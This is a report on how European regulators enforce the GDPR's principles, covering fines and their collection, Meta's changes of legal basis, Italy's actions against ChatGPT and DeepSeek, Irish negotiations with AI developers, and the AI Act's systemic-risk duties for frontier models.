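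The CJEU reversed this on 10 February 2026. It held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) that the Board's decision affected WhatsApp directly, because it definitively settled the matters referred to the Board and the national authorities could not change the result. The CJEU sent the case back to the General Court, which must now examine the merits, including whether WhatsApp breached the GDPR. The judgment came more than four years after the fine and did not change the amount.

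The ruling matters for the principles because the Board has decided much of what they mean in these disputes. The General Court can now review the Board's reasoning directly, and its interpretation would be influential throughout the EU. But a company can pursue two cases about one fine, in Ireland and in Luxembourg, which may further delay a final result.

Meta and TikTok have also challenged binding decisions of the Board in the General Court, and the WhatsApp judgment removes the main procedural obstacle to their cases. The Board won a related case on the substance in January 2025, when the General Court held that the Board had the power to order a new investigation of Meta that the DPC had refused to open.

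## Have the fines changed what firms do?

Meta has twice changed the legal basis for its advertising since Ireland's DPC fined it €390 million at the end of 2022. In April 2026 its appeal was still pending and it had paid none of the fine. Other companies have also changed their products long before paying anything. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the change is due to the fines and how much to the orders, court judgments and publicity that came with them.

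### Fines announced and fines paid

The two most quoted totals come from law firms. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts all fines since May 2018 at €7.1 billion, including about €1.2 billion in the latest year. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) reports €6.11 billion up to 1 March 2026.

Amazon's €746 million fine in Luxembourg probably accounts for most of the gap. DLA Piper published its survey two months before a court annulled that fine, and so still counted it. CMS now counts it as zero, which helps explain why its total rose by only €487.6 million in a year when the DPC fined TikTok €530 million. The rest of the gap may be fines that authorities reported only as totals. DLA Piper also warns that its €1.1 billion figure for France includes fines under a separate law on cookies.

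Official figures are also inconsistent. For 2025, the EDPB (2026) puts the total at €1.146 billion in the text of its annual report and €1.161 billion in the table below. The table lists 2,161 fines in 30 countries. Ireland and France account for 88% of the value, while Slovakia's 542 fines total less than €0.5 million. CMS added only 440 fines to its main count in roughly the same period, so most fines are small and never appear in the public database.

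All these totals count fines when authorities announce them, which may be years before anyone pays. In Ireland, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection until the court has decided. The Data Protection Commission publishes the status of every fine it has imposed. On 20 April 2026 the position was as follows:

| Status | Number of entries | Amount | Share of total |
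|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million | 0.5% |
| Appeal pending | 12 | €4,018 million | 99.5% |
| Not yet confirmed by a court | 2 | €0.1 million | Under 0.01% |

Meta paid €17 million of the €20.1 million collected. It was fined for breaching the accountability principle, because it could not readily demonstrate the security measures it had in place during a series of data breaches in 2018. The other 20 fines total €3.1 million, and more than half of them were on public bodies such as universities, councils and the child protection agency.

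The DPC does not regard any of the unpaid fines as uncollectable, according to The Story's *Billions in data protection fines imposed, just €20 million collected*. The DPC said many of the appeals depended on WhatsApp's case at the EU Court of Justice. In February 2026 the Court ruled only on whether WhatsApp could sue the EDPB, so those appeals are still waiting.

The Irish fines under appeal make up 57% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that DLA Piper has counted, and Amazon's annulled fine makes up another 11%. At least two thirds of the value of all GDPR fines is therefore under appeal or annulled, not counting appeals in other countries.

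Companies do less well in court when success is measured by the number of decisions. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) notes that companies and other organisations often challenge decisions against them, usually on procedural grounds. They challenged all 26 decisions in Romania and 23% of those in the Netherlands. Their success rate was highest in Belgium, at 39%. Courts can also raise a fine. After the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about the Danish furniture chain ILVA, a Danish court increased ILVA's fine from about €13,300 to about €200,700, the level the data protection authority had originally proposed.

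### What is the threat of a fine worth?

A company that cares only about money would compare what it gains from breaking the law with the penalty it expects. Let *p* be the chance that an authority fines the company, *s* the chance that the fine survives in court, *F* the size of the fine, *t* the number of years until payment and *d* the annual discount rate, which reflects that money paid later costs the company less. The expected penalty is then:

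*E = p × s × F / (1 + d)^t*

For most companies *p* is very low. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis of EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023, found that 1.3% of cases before the authorities ended in a fine, and only 0.26% in Ireland. These cases include trivial and unfounded complaints, but many breaches never lead to a complaint. In 2025 the DPC received 16,160 new cases from individuals and imposed four fines (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Complaints often end in a settlement instead. Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association* reported, citing the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, that 83% of cross-border complaints to the DPC were settled.

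A very large platform faces a much higher chance of a fine, because campaigners and several authorities watch it closely. Suppose such a company has an annual turnover of €50 billion and a profit of €10 billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the economists Frey and Presidente that the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1%. If the same percentage applied to this company, it would save €210 million a year by ignoring the law. If an authority stopped it after five years, the savings would be worth about €840 million at a discount rate of 8%.

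If a firm has a 50% chance of being fined €390 million, as Meta was, a 61% chance that the fine survives, and eight years before it pays, the expected penalty is €64 million, or about 8% of the gain. The 61% is implied by the Belgian success rate. The eight years are based on Meta's case, in which the decision took more than four and a half years and the appeal had lasted another three by April 2026. The table shows the results when one or more of these assumptions change.

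| Change | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| None | €64 million |
| The company pays after five years instead of eight | €81 million |
| The fine is certain to survive in court | €105 million |
| The authority is certain to impose a fine | €129 million |
| The fine is €2 billion, the 4% maximum | €330 million |
| All four | €1,360 million |

No single change brings the penalty close to the gain. Even the maximum fine would deter this company only if it also thought it would very probably have to pay. Delay affects the fine less than might be expected. But if an authority ordered the company to stop after two years instead of five, the gain would fall by about €460 million, seven times the expected fine.

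These numbers are illustrative, and the gain is especially uncertain. The 2.1% is an average across firms that complied to very different degrees, so full compliance could cost much more. Article 83 lets an authority consider how much a company gained financially from a breach, which would raise the fine where the gain was large. The formula also leaves out legal fees, compensation claims and reputational damage. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a study written while the GDPR was still a proposal, suggests that some firms may fear public shaming more than a fine. It also quotes a warning from environmental law that too low a fine "can have a perverse learning effect", since a polluter that pays it learns that polluting is cheap.

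Fines seem to influence decisions inside companies more than the formula implies. Noyb asked data protection professionals what influences decision makers. Of the respondents, 67.4% said that a decision fining their own company would make it comply more, and 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations. These are opinions about what would work, collected by a group that wants more fines, but the second figure is plausible. A compliance officer who wants to delay a product launch can point to a competitor's fine, and the manager probably does not calculate the chance that a court will annul it.

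### Meta's changes of legal basis

Meta's advertising is the best-documented example of a company changing its conduct under repeated pressure.

| Date | What regulators or courts did | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The GDPR began to apply | Switched from consent to contract |
| December 2022 | The DPC fined Meta €390 million and gave it three months to comply | Switched to legitimate interest on 5 April 2023 and let users object |
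| July 2023 | The EU Court of Justice rejected legitimate interest for personalised advertising without consent; Norway announced a temporary ban | Said on 1 August that it would ask for consent |
| October 2023 | The EDPB told the DPC to ban the advertising on either basis throughout the European Economic Area | From November, asked users to consent or pay from €9.99 a month |
| April 2024 | The EDPB said that large platforms would usually need to offer more than these two options | In November, cut the price to €5.99 and added a free version with less personalised advertising |
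| April 2025 | The European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act | Agreed to offer users a new choice from January 2026 |

Meta's first response to the Irish decision changed very little for users. The DPC had rejected the contract as a legal basis, so Meta switched to legitimate interest, another basis listed in Article 6, just as the DPC's deadline expired. It went on showing personalised advertisements to everyone who did not fill in an objection form. Meta had complied with the literal terms of the order, and regulators had to begin again.

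Meta moved to consent after two events in July 2023. On 4 July the Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, and the judgment made Meta's new position very hard to defend anywhere in the EU. Ten days later Norway's data protection authority used the GDPR's urgency procedure, which lets an authority act in its own country for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. The Norwegian authority banned the advertising from 4 August unless users consented, and threatened a penalty of one million kroner (about €90,000) a day. At that rate the penalty would have taken almost twelve years to reach €390 million. Meta announced the change before the ban began.

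Norway was not solely responsible for Meta's move to consent, since the judgment applied throughout the EU and the DPC was also assessing Meta's compliance. But the fine can hardly explain the timing, because Meta owed the same €390 million whether it moved or not, and its appeal had already postponed payment.

Meta's next change, the free version with less personalised advertising, is the clearest case of the company agreeing to use less data. Meta made this change after the Commission provisionally found that it had breached the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law for the largest online platforms. Article 5(2) of that Act requires these platforms to get consent before combining personal data from different services, and to offer a less personalised alternative to users who refuse. This rule is much more specific than the GDPR's principles of fairness and data minimisation, and Meta could not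 satisfy it by choosing another legal basis.

Meta still contests much of this. According to the EDPB, Meta's case against the October 2023 decision was ongoing when the Board published its annual report, and Meta has appealed the General Court's refusal to review the 2024 opinion on "consent or pay" models. Meta asked Facebook users for consent more than five years after the first complaint, and in the meantime it earned money from advertising that regulators later found unlawful.

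### What studies of firms have measured

One company's history may not be typical, so economists and computer scientists have looked for changes across many firms. Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR began to apply, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the comparison predicted and did about 15% less computing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data are a small part of most firms' costs. It also notes that small firms bore more of the burden than large ones.

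Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left probably misused data, but others may have been harmless, with developers who could not afford to find out what the law required. The number of exits doesn't separate the two groups, so it doesn't measure how much the law protected users.

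Both studies measure the effect of the law as a whole, including its specific rules. Most of the changes also began before January 2019, when the CNIL imposed the first large fine, €50 million on Google. Firms in 2018 were responding to a new law with high maximum fines and did not yet know how authorities would enforce it.

Some of the early changes did not last. Johnson and colleagues found that use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, fell by 15% across more than 27,000 websites in the first week after the GDPR took effect, but returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. Other early results conflict. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) cites a study that found about 40% fewer connections to third parties after the GDPR, while *Clash of the Trackers* (2019) cites a study of 1,200 popular European websites that found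 no significant change overall. The studies used different samples and measures, but the rebound in vendor use is what one would expect if firms first overestimated the risk of a fine and then saw little enforcement.

### What happened after fines over cookie banners

Researchers can study the effect of fines more closely through cookie banners, because a website's conduct is visible from outside. For *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues replayed archived versions of 11,364 websites from 30 countries at 25 points between 2018 and 2024. They checked whether banners on sites with tracking cookies offered a way to reject them. The share that complied rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

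The tool found only about half of the banners the researchers identified by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. Compliance was higher in countries whose authorities had issued more guidance and taken more action. This is a correlation, and the effects of guidance and action are hard to separate because authorities often did both. One of the researchers also works for the CNIL, whose actions the study covers.

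In the best-known action, in December 2021, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. It imposed the fines under France's cookie law, which uses the GDPR's definition of consent. The CNIL also ordered both companies to add a simple way to refuse within three months, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Google then changed its banners throughout the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France as well, although the decision applied only to users in France. Google and Meta may have been responding to the order more than to the fines.

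Many companies that the CNIL had not fined seem to have changed their banners too, though no order required them to. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) found that most websites comply quickly once a ruling has condemned a particular design, such as a banner with boxes already ticked. Where there is no ruling, questionable designs can spread. The study found that 6.3% of EU websites made visitors accept tracking or pay, compared with 0.7% in an earlier sample. Much of a fine's effect on other companies may therefore come from the reasons that the authority publishes with it, because a decision that a banner must have a "reject" button is as easy to follow as a specific rule.

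The CNIL's earlier fine on Google shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a single penalty. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that traffic from EU users to the websites in its sample fell by a further 5.1% after the fine, relative to traffic from elsewhere. The fall was not specific to France, which could mean that news of the fine made enforcement more credible across Europe. But traffic was already declining before the fine, and the estimate does not adjust for that trend. It also measures only website visits, so it cannot show whether companies handled data any better.

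### Do documents replace protection?

Critics object that much of what companies do in response to broad duties is symbolic. The argument comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied American employers under civil rights laws that banned discrimination without setting out how to prevent it. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Judges gradually came to treat these as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped decide what the law required of them. Edelman and colleagues traced this change in the courts through about a thousand federal decisions from 1965 to 1999.

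The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Waldman argued that companies turn a duty to protect people into a paper trail of policies, training records and impact assessments. Compliance staff see their job as reducing the company's legal risk, outside vendors sell them software that promises GDPR compliance, and the engineers designing products may never hear about any of it.

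The market for cookie banners supports the part of this argument about vendors. Many websites buy their banners from specialised companies, which did not converge on lawful designs as enforcement increased, although Dimova and colleagues had expected them to. Among the five most popular products, the share of pages with a "reject" button ranged from 13.39% to 55.16%, and most of the improvement came from choices made by website owners. A website could therefore buy a compliance product and display a banner on every page without giving visitors a simple way to refuse.

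But compliance staff sometimes do more than produce paperwork. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in five countries before the GDPR. They found that officers in the United States and Germany were influential and took part in product decisions, while those in Spain and France had less influence and worked more on meeting formal requirements. Bamberger and Mulligan thought that broad duties helped officers gain influence when the regulator was active, because managers who could not predict what it would do next needed an expert with authority inside the company. This agrees with Black's view that regulation by principle strengthens a compliance department that is already strong.

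The European Commission's 2024 report describes a similar effect under the GDPR, where it credits large fines with making private companies "take data protection seriously". The phrase comes from interviews with data protection authorities, which have an obvious interest in believing that fines work.

Edelman's theory also depends on judges and regulators accepting the documents, and European authorities have often refused to. The Greek authority treated the statement that PwC's employees had signed as a further fault. In 2025 the CNIL fined the Paris department store La Samaritaine €100,000 over hidden cameras, partly because the store had not involved its data protection officer in the decision. That failure is close to the problem Waldman described.

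However, the fault requirement may make documents more valuable. A company that commissioned a careful legal assessment but reached the wrong conclusion can argue that it was not negligent. If courts readily accept that argument, a well-written assessment could protect a company from a fine even when its product breaks the law. Luxembourg's CNPD must soon decide how much weight to give Amazon's assessment.

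### Orders and bans

In *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, called compliance orders the most powerful tool in the GDPR because they force an organisation to change what it does with data. The group found only 49 such orders and 28 fines in the EDPB's register of cross-border decisions over four and a half years. Of 159 enforcement measures, 64% were reprimands, which neither cost money nor require any change.

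An order matters most where a fine makes little sense. In June 2025 the DPC fined Ireland's Department of Social Protection €550,000 over its use of facial recognition when registering people for a public services card. Collected fines go to the Irish government's central fund, so this one would move money from one part of the state to another. The DPC also ordered the department to stop processing the biometric data within nine months unless it could identify a valid legal basis, and that order could end the practice.

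For a large company, too, an order may be a far bigger threat than the fine. When the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Facebook users' data to the United States, it also ordered the company to suspend the transfers within five months. Facebook could not easily have operated in Europe without them. Nobody found out whether Meta would have complied, because in July the European Commission approved a new legal framework for such transfers. So an order with very large consequences may put as much pressure on governments to change the law as on the company to comply.

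Orders have their own weaknesses. A court may suspend an order that is too vague, as happened with Amazon, or the company may find another justification for the same conduct, as Meta did in April 2023. An order also lets the company keep what it had already earned, which only a fine or compensation can take away. A company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 4% of turnover, so orders depend partly on fines being credible.

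Sometimes a company changes its practices before the authority penalises it. TikTok made the accounts of children under 16 private by default in January 2021. Eight months later, the DPC opened an inquiry that centred on the earlier public default, and it announced a €345 million fine in September 2023. TikTok may have made the change because of bad publicity, pressure from other regulators or the possibility of a fine.

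## What happened when regulators applied the principles to generative AI developers?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of an Italian order in March 2023, but it has never had to pay a fine for how it launched the service. Several other large AI developers have also paused or altered a product under pressure from regulators, but final decisions on whether they broke the law are very rare.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

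OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so any national authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some users see the titles of other people's chats, and may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

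The fault prompted the ban, but the Garante was mostly worried about how the service worked. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists its concerns: OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on that data, produced false information about real people, and did not check users' ages although the service was meant for people over 13.

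On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI took nine measures. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had carried out the seven due by the end of the month, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. The table combines two measures on the right to object.

| What the Garante ordered | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data for training, including data about people who don't use ChatGPT | Published a privacy policy covering training |
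| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training | Added online forms |
| Let people correct false information about themselves, or erase their data if correction was technically impossible | Was still researching correction, but accepted requests by email or form |
| Show users the privacy information before they register | Added links to the home, log-in and registration pages |
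| Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training, and choose consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| Add an age gate based on the age users declare | Asked new users for a date of birth, refused those under 13, and asked older minors to confirm parental consent |
| Propose a way to verify ages by 31 May and introduce it by 30 September | Suggested five methods, then chose an outside company, Yoti |
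| Run a campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed in advance | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |

Most of these measures are specific rules that the Garante derived from broader duties, and OpenAI could follow them in 17 days. The Garante was less specific about age verification. OpenAI pointed out that Europe had no common position, and the Garante replied that under the accountability principle the company had to choose a method itself. Luxembourg's authority gave Amazon much the same answer. The media campaign led to a longer dispute. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed its content with the regulator, and later judged the company's revised plans unlikely to reach enough people.

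The changes were real but limited. A child could still enter a false date of birth, and OpenAI had not found a way to correct errors in the model's output about people. None of the nine measures required the company to retrain or withdraw a model it had already built.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante began penalty proceedings in January 2024. On 2 November it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign across Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach, had given people too little information, had launched without age checks, and had not run the campaign the Garante ordered in 2023.

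The Garante also found that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis for training before training began. It based this finding on the accountability principle together with Article 6, as in the Greek case against PwC. OpenAI had told the Garante that the first draft of its impact assessment dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release. Inaccuracy had been one of the reasons for the ban, but the Garante did not fine OpenAI for it.

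OpenAI challenged the fine in court, and in March 2025 a judge in Rome suspended it on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the same court annulled the Garante's decision because the power to decide had passed to Ireland.

OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach. Ireland's DPC recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, the day the company also moved its European users to the subsidiary, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. The DPC then became lead authority. The GDPR does not explicitly say what happens to a case that another authority has already opened, so the court in Tribunale di Roma (2026) relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already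 made its final decision. The Garante made its decision more than eight months after the DPC became lead authority, which was too late for it to keep the case.

The Garante had tried to divide the case. It sent Ireland the material on breaches that were still continuing and kept those it considered finished, arguing that the rules in force at the time of a breach should determine who could punish it. The judge gave several reasons for rejecting this:

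- The EDPB had written that the question arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, which does not exclude finished ones.
- Whether a breach has ended is often disputed, and a court would have to examine the substance of the case before it knew which authority could bring it.
- Other authorities with open cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the court considered only this one. It therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether its privacy information was adequate, or whether the fine was too high. It also did not decide whether the GDPR applied to OpenAI when ChatGPT launched, which the company disputed.

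The Garante could appeal to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione. It told reporters in March 2026 that it could not decide whether to appeal before seeing the full reasoning, which was published on 28 May. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted that an appeal was still possible in June, but none appears to have become public since. The Garante did not mention one in July when it summarised its annual report.

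### Can any authority still judge the launch?

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the data protection lawyer Giulio Monga argue that the ruling may have left no regulator in charge. They say the court explained why the Garante lost its power but not how the DPC could have gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in the authority's country, so if a breach ended before that establishment existed, it is hard to see what connects the breach to Ireland.

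The unreported data breach is the best example. A company must report a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, so OpenAI's deadline passed at about the time it was setting up its Irish subsidiary, almost a year before the DPC recognised the subsidiary. If Christakis and Monga are right, no authority can now punish OpenAI for missing that deadline.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm disagrees, arguing in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) that the case file "merely changes hands" and that the DPC will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. The EDPB's opinion that a transferred case continues before the new lead authority supports this view. The DPC could also investigate any failure that continued after February 2024, such as training without a valid legal basis. The gap is therefore probably narrower than Christakis and Monga fear, and most serious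 for one-off breaches that ended early.

The ruling also gives foreign companies a reason to delay opening an EU subsidiary. A foreign developer could launch a product throughout the EU, wait to see which authorities object, and open a subsidiary in the country of its choice before any of them reaches a final decision. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen authorities are investigating separately. If a DeepSeek subsidiary were recognised a month before the first fine, all of those cases would stop under the court's reasoning.

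But the judgment comes from a single judge at first instance, and courts in other countries need not follow it. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU Court of Justice may have to settle the question. The judgment also leaves authorities free to take urgent provisional measures, so Italy could probably still impose a temporary ban on a company whose lead authority is in Ireland.

### Pauses and undertakings in Ireland

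The DPC has relied mainly on negotiation with AI developers. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025, after the EDPB issued Opinion 28/2024. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta had by then given users clearer notices and a better way to object, removed identifying details from the training data, and added filters to the model's output.

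The DPC required Meta and LinkedIn to improve transparency, minimise data and protect under-18s, but it still has not found either company's training compliant, according to *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The companies can therefore continue training without knowing whether the DPC will later object.

The DPC was more forceful with X, the social network whose users' posts helped train the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts for training. No lead authority had used its power to seek such an order against an AI developer before. X agreed to end the disputed processing permanently, and the case closed in September without a judgment on whether the training had been lawful.

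The settlement did not end the DPC's concerns about Grok:

- In 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' posts to train Grok. It is examining lawfulness, purpose limitation and transparency.
- In February 2026 it opened another, after people had apparently used Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children, and publish them on X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). This inquiry covers the Article 5 principles as well as Articles 6, 25 and 35, according to GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* (2026). The European Commission is examining Grok separately under the Digital Services Act.
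- In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training models on information about other people that Grok Bot, its AI agent, had gathered. X suspended the practice, as reported in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

Neither inquiry appears to have led to a decision yet. X agreed to stop each time, but the DPC had to intervene again two years after X's first undertaking, over a new source of training data. A reasoned decision in 2024 on what the principles require might have made it harder for X to use this kind of data, although X could have argued that an AI agent raised different questions.

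The DPC has also tried to intervene earlier. It reviewed OpenAI's impact assessment for the ChatGPT Agent feature before the company launched it in the EU. A regulator may be able to influence a product at this stage, while it is still easy to change, but outsiders can rarely tell what the regulator asked for or whether the company agreed.

### Bans in Italy

The Garante has continued to use bans. In early 2025 it barred two Chinese companies that run DeepSeek's chatbot from processing Italian users' data, days after the app reached millions of downloads (Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, 2026). DeepSeek had failed to engage with the GDPR's requirements. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum said the ban was still in place and the service was effectively excluded from the Italian market.

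OpenAI changed its product in response to its ban, but DeepSeek did not. A ban gives an authority leverage only if the company wants to keep serving the country. If the company would rather leave, a ban can still stop it from collecting more data from people there, but does little about data it already holds or users elsewhere in Europe.

### Did enforcement disappear or change form?

A March 2026 Cross-Border Data Forum article summed up the record as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". After Italy's ban, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT, and the EDPB created a taskforce to coordinate them. Soon after Italy fined OpenAI, a representative of another authority said that its decision on the company was ready and about to be published. It had not appeared by March 2026, and the Italian decision, the only final one about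 ChatGPT's launch, had just been annulled.

The Forum suggested that political pressure not to hinder innovation might have influenced the authorities. Two large fines later in 2026 count against a general retreat from enforcement. In September the DPC fined Google €403 million for processing users' location data unlawfully and unfairly, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026). In November the Garante fined Meta €805 million over a Facebook feature that scanned the photo galleries of Android phones to suggest pictures to post.

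Slow procedure explains at least part of the lack of decisions about AI. The DPC's inquiry into Google began in 2020. If the inquiry it opened in 2025 into Grok's training also takes about six years, it will end in about 2031. By then, X will probably have replaced those models many times.

The Italian case against Meta took only 16 months. imgpress' *Facebook* (2026), which reproduces the Garante's announcement, says the case fell under Italy's version of the ePrivacy rules, a separate EU law requiring consent before a company accesses information on someone's phone. Those rules have no lead-authority system, so the Garante rejected Meta's argument that only Ireland could act. It also did not have to weigh Meta's interests against those of its users or prove that anyone had suffered harm. It ordered Meta to ask for separate consent and switch the feature off by default within 60 days. The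 investigation did not cover AI training, and Meta denies using the photos for that. The fine is also too recent to have been tested in court. Still, the Garante could act faster and more forcefully with a specific rule and a clear right to decide than it could against OpenAI.

Regulators have also formally penalized smaller chatbot companies. In 2026 the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, €158,000 for data protection failures (Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*). A fine of that size would have very little effect on OpenAI or Meta.

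Much of the evidence for a more favourable view comes from the Forum itself. It credits the authorities with reshaping how AI companies operate in Europe, and says that OpenAI and others would not have appointed data protection officers or published European privacy policies voluntarily. This may overstate the authorities' effect. OpenAI also benefited from its Irish subsidiary, which gave it a single lead authority in place of many separate investigations. No one can know which safeguards Meta would have added without the DPC's intervention.

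The timing nevertheless supports the claim that orders and negotiation worked where fines did not. OpenAI made its main changes about 18 months before the fine, while it was trying to reopen ChatGPT in Italy. Meta revised its plans while its training was on hold, and X gave its undertaking during urgent court proceedings. In each case the regulator could delay something the company wanted to do soon. But orders and negotiation left the meaning of the principles largely unsettled. After four years of generative AI, no European court has decided in any of these cases how much personal data a developer may use for training or what safeguards it must provide.

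### The proposed change to the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed legislation to settle part of the question. Its Digital Omnibus, published on 19 November 2025, consists of two linked instruments (Technology's Legal Edge, *Digital autofocus*, 2025). One amends the AI Act, and the other covers data, privacy and AI, including the GDPR.

The GDPR proposal would confirm that a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop or operate an AI system, subject to the usual balancing test. The company would also have to minimise data when choosing sources, be more open about the training, and give everyone an unconditional right to object. Another provision would allow small amounts of sensitive data to remain in a training set if the developer had tried to avoid collecting them and removed what it found, unless removal took disproportionate effort. The Commission also wants to narrow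 the definition of personal data, which could put some training data outside the GDPR.

These changes had not been adopted by June 2026, when PPC Land still described them as proposals. They would add less certainty about legitimate interest than developers might hope, because the EDPB already accepts that basis in principle and the balancing test would remain open-ended. The unconditional right to object would be more specific than the present law, which lets a company refuse some objections if it has compelling grounds. The proposal might not have spared OpenAI the Garante's finding on training, because the Garante accepted in April 2023 that OpenAI could choose legitimate interest and fined it for being unable to prove that it had chosen any legal basis before training began.

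## What open-ended duties do frontier AI developers now have?

The GDPR applies to AI developers only when they handle personal data, so it does little about a model that helps someone make a weapon or attack a power grid. Article 55 of the AI Act covers such dangers. Under it, providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

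### Which models the duties cover

Under the Act's definition, a systemic risk meets three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
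- It can spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

The first condition excludes dangers that much weaker models also pose. A model that writes convincing spam probably creates no systemic risk, since older models can write spam too, but one that finds unknown flaws in banking software faster than any earlier model might. What counts as a systemic risk therefore changes as the technology improves, and applying the definition always takes judgment.

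To make high-impact capabilities easier to identify, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that its model is still less capable than the best ones. According to the Commission, the duties apply unless it accepts this argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties.

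The threshold is easy to check, but it may already be out of date. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary, and the chairs urged it to consider measures of capability as well as computing power.

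### Open-ended and checkable words in Article 55

The table shows which parts of each duty need interpretation and which an official could check fairly directly. The quoted words come from the Future of Life Institute's online copy of *Article 55*.

| Duty | Open-ended words | What an official can check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | "standardised protocols"; "state of the art" | Whether the developer documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously |
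| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | "possible"; "mitigate"; "systemic risks" | Very little |
| Track, document and report serious incidents | "relevant information"; "without undue delay" | Whether and when the developer sent a report |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | "adequate level" | Very little |

The duty to mitigate is the most open-ended because Article 55 sets no maximum acceptable level of risk. If a developer halves the chance that its model will help someone grow a dangerous virus, it has mitigated the risk, but the article gives no way to tell whether that is enough. The "state of the art" is also hard to establish. The EDPB could not establish it even for TikTok's age checks, and methods for testing AI models change much faster.

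The GDPR supplements its principles with detailed articles in the same binding law, but most of the detail on Article 55 of the AI Act is in the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

### How the Code of Practice fills the gap

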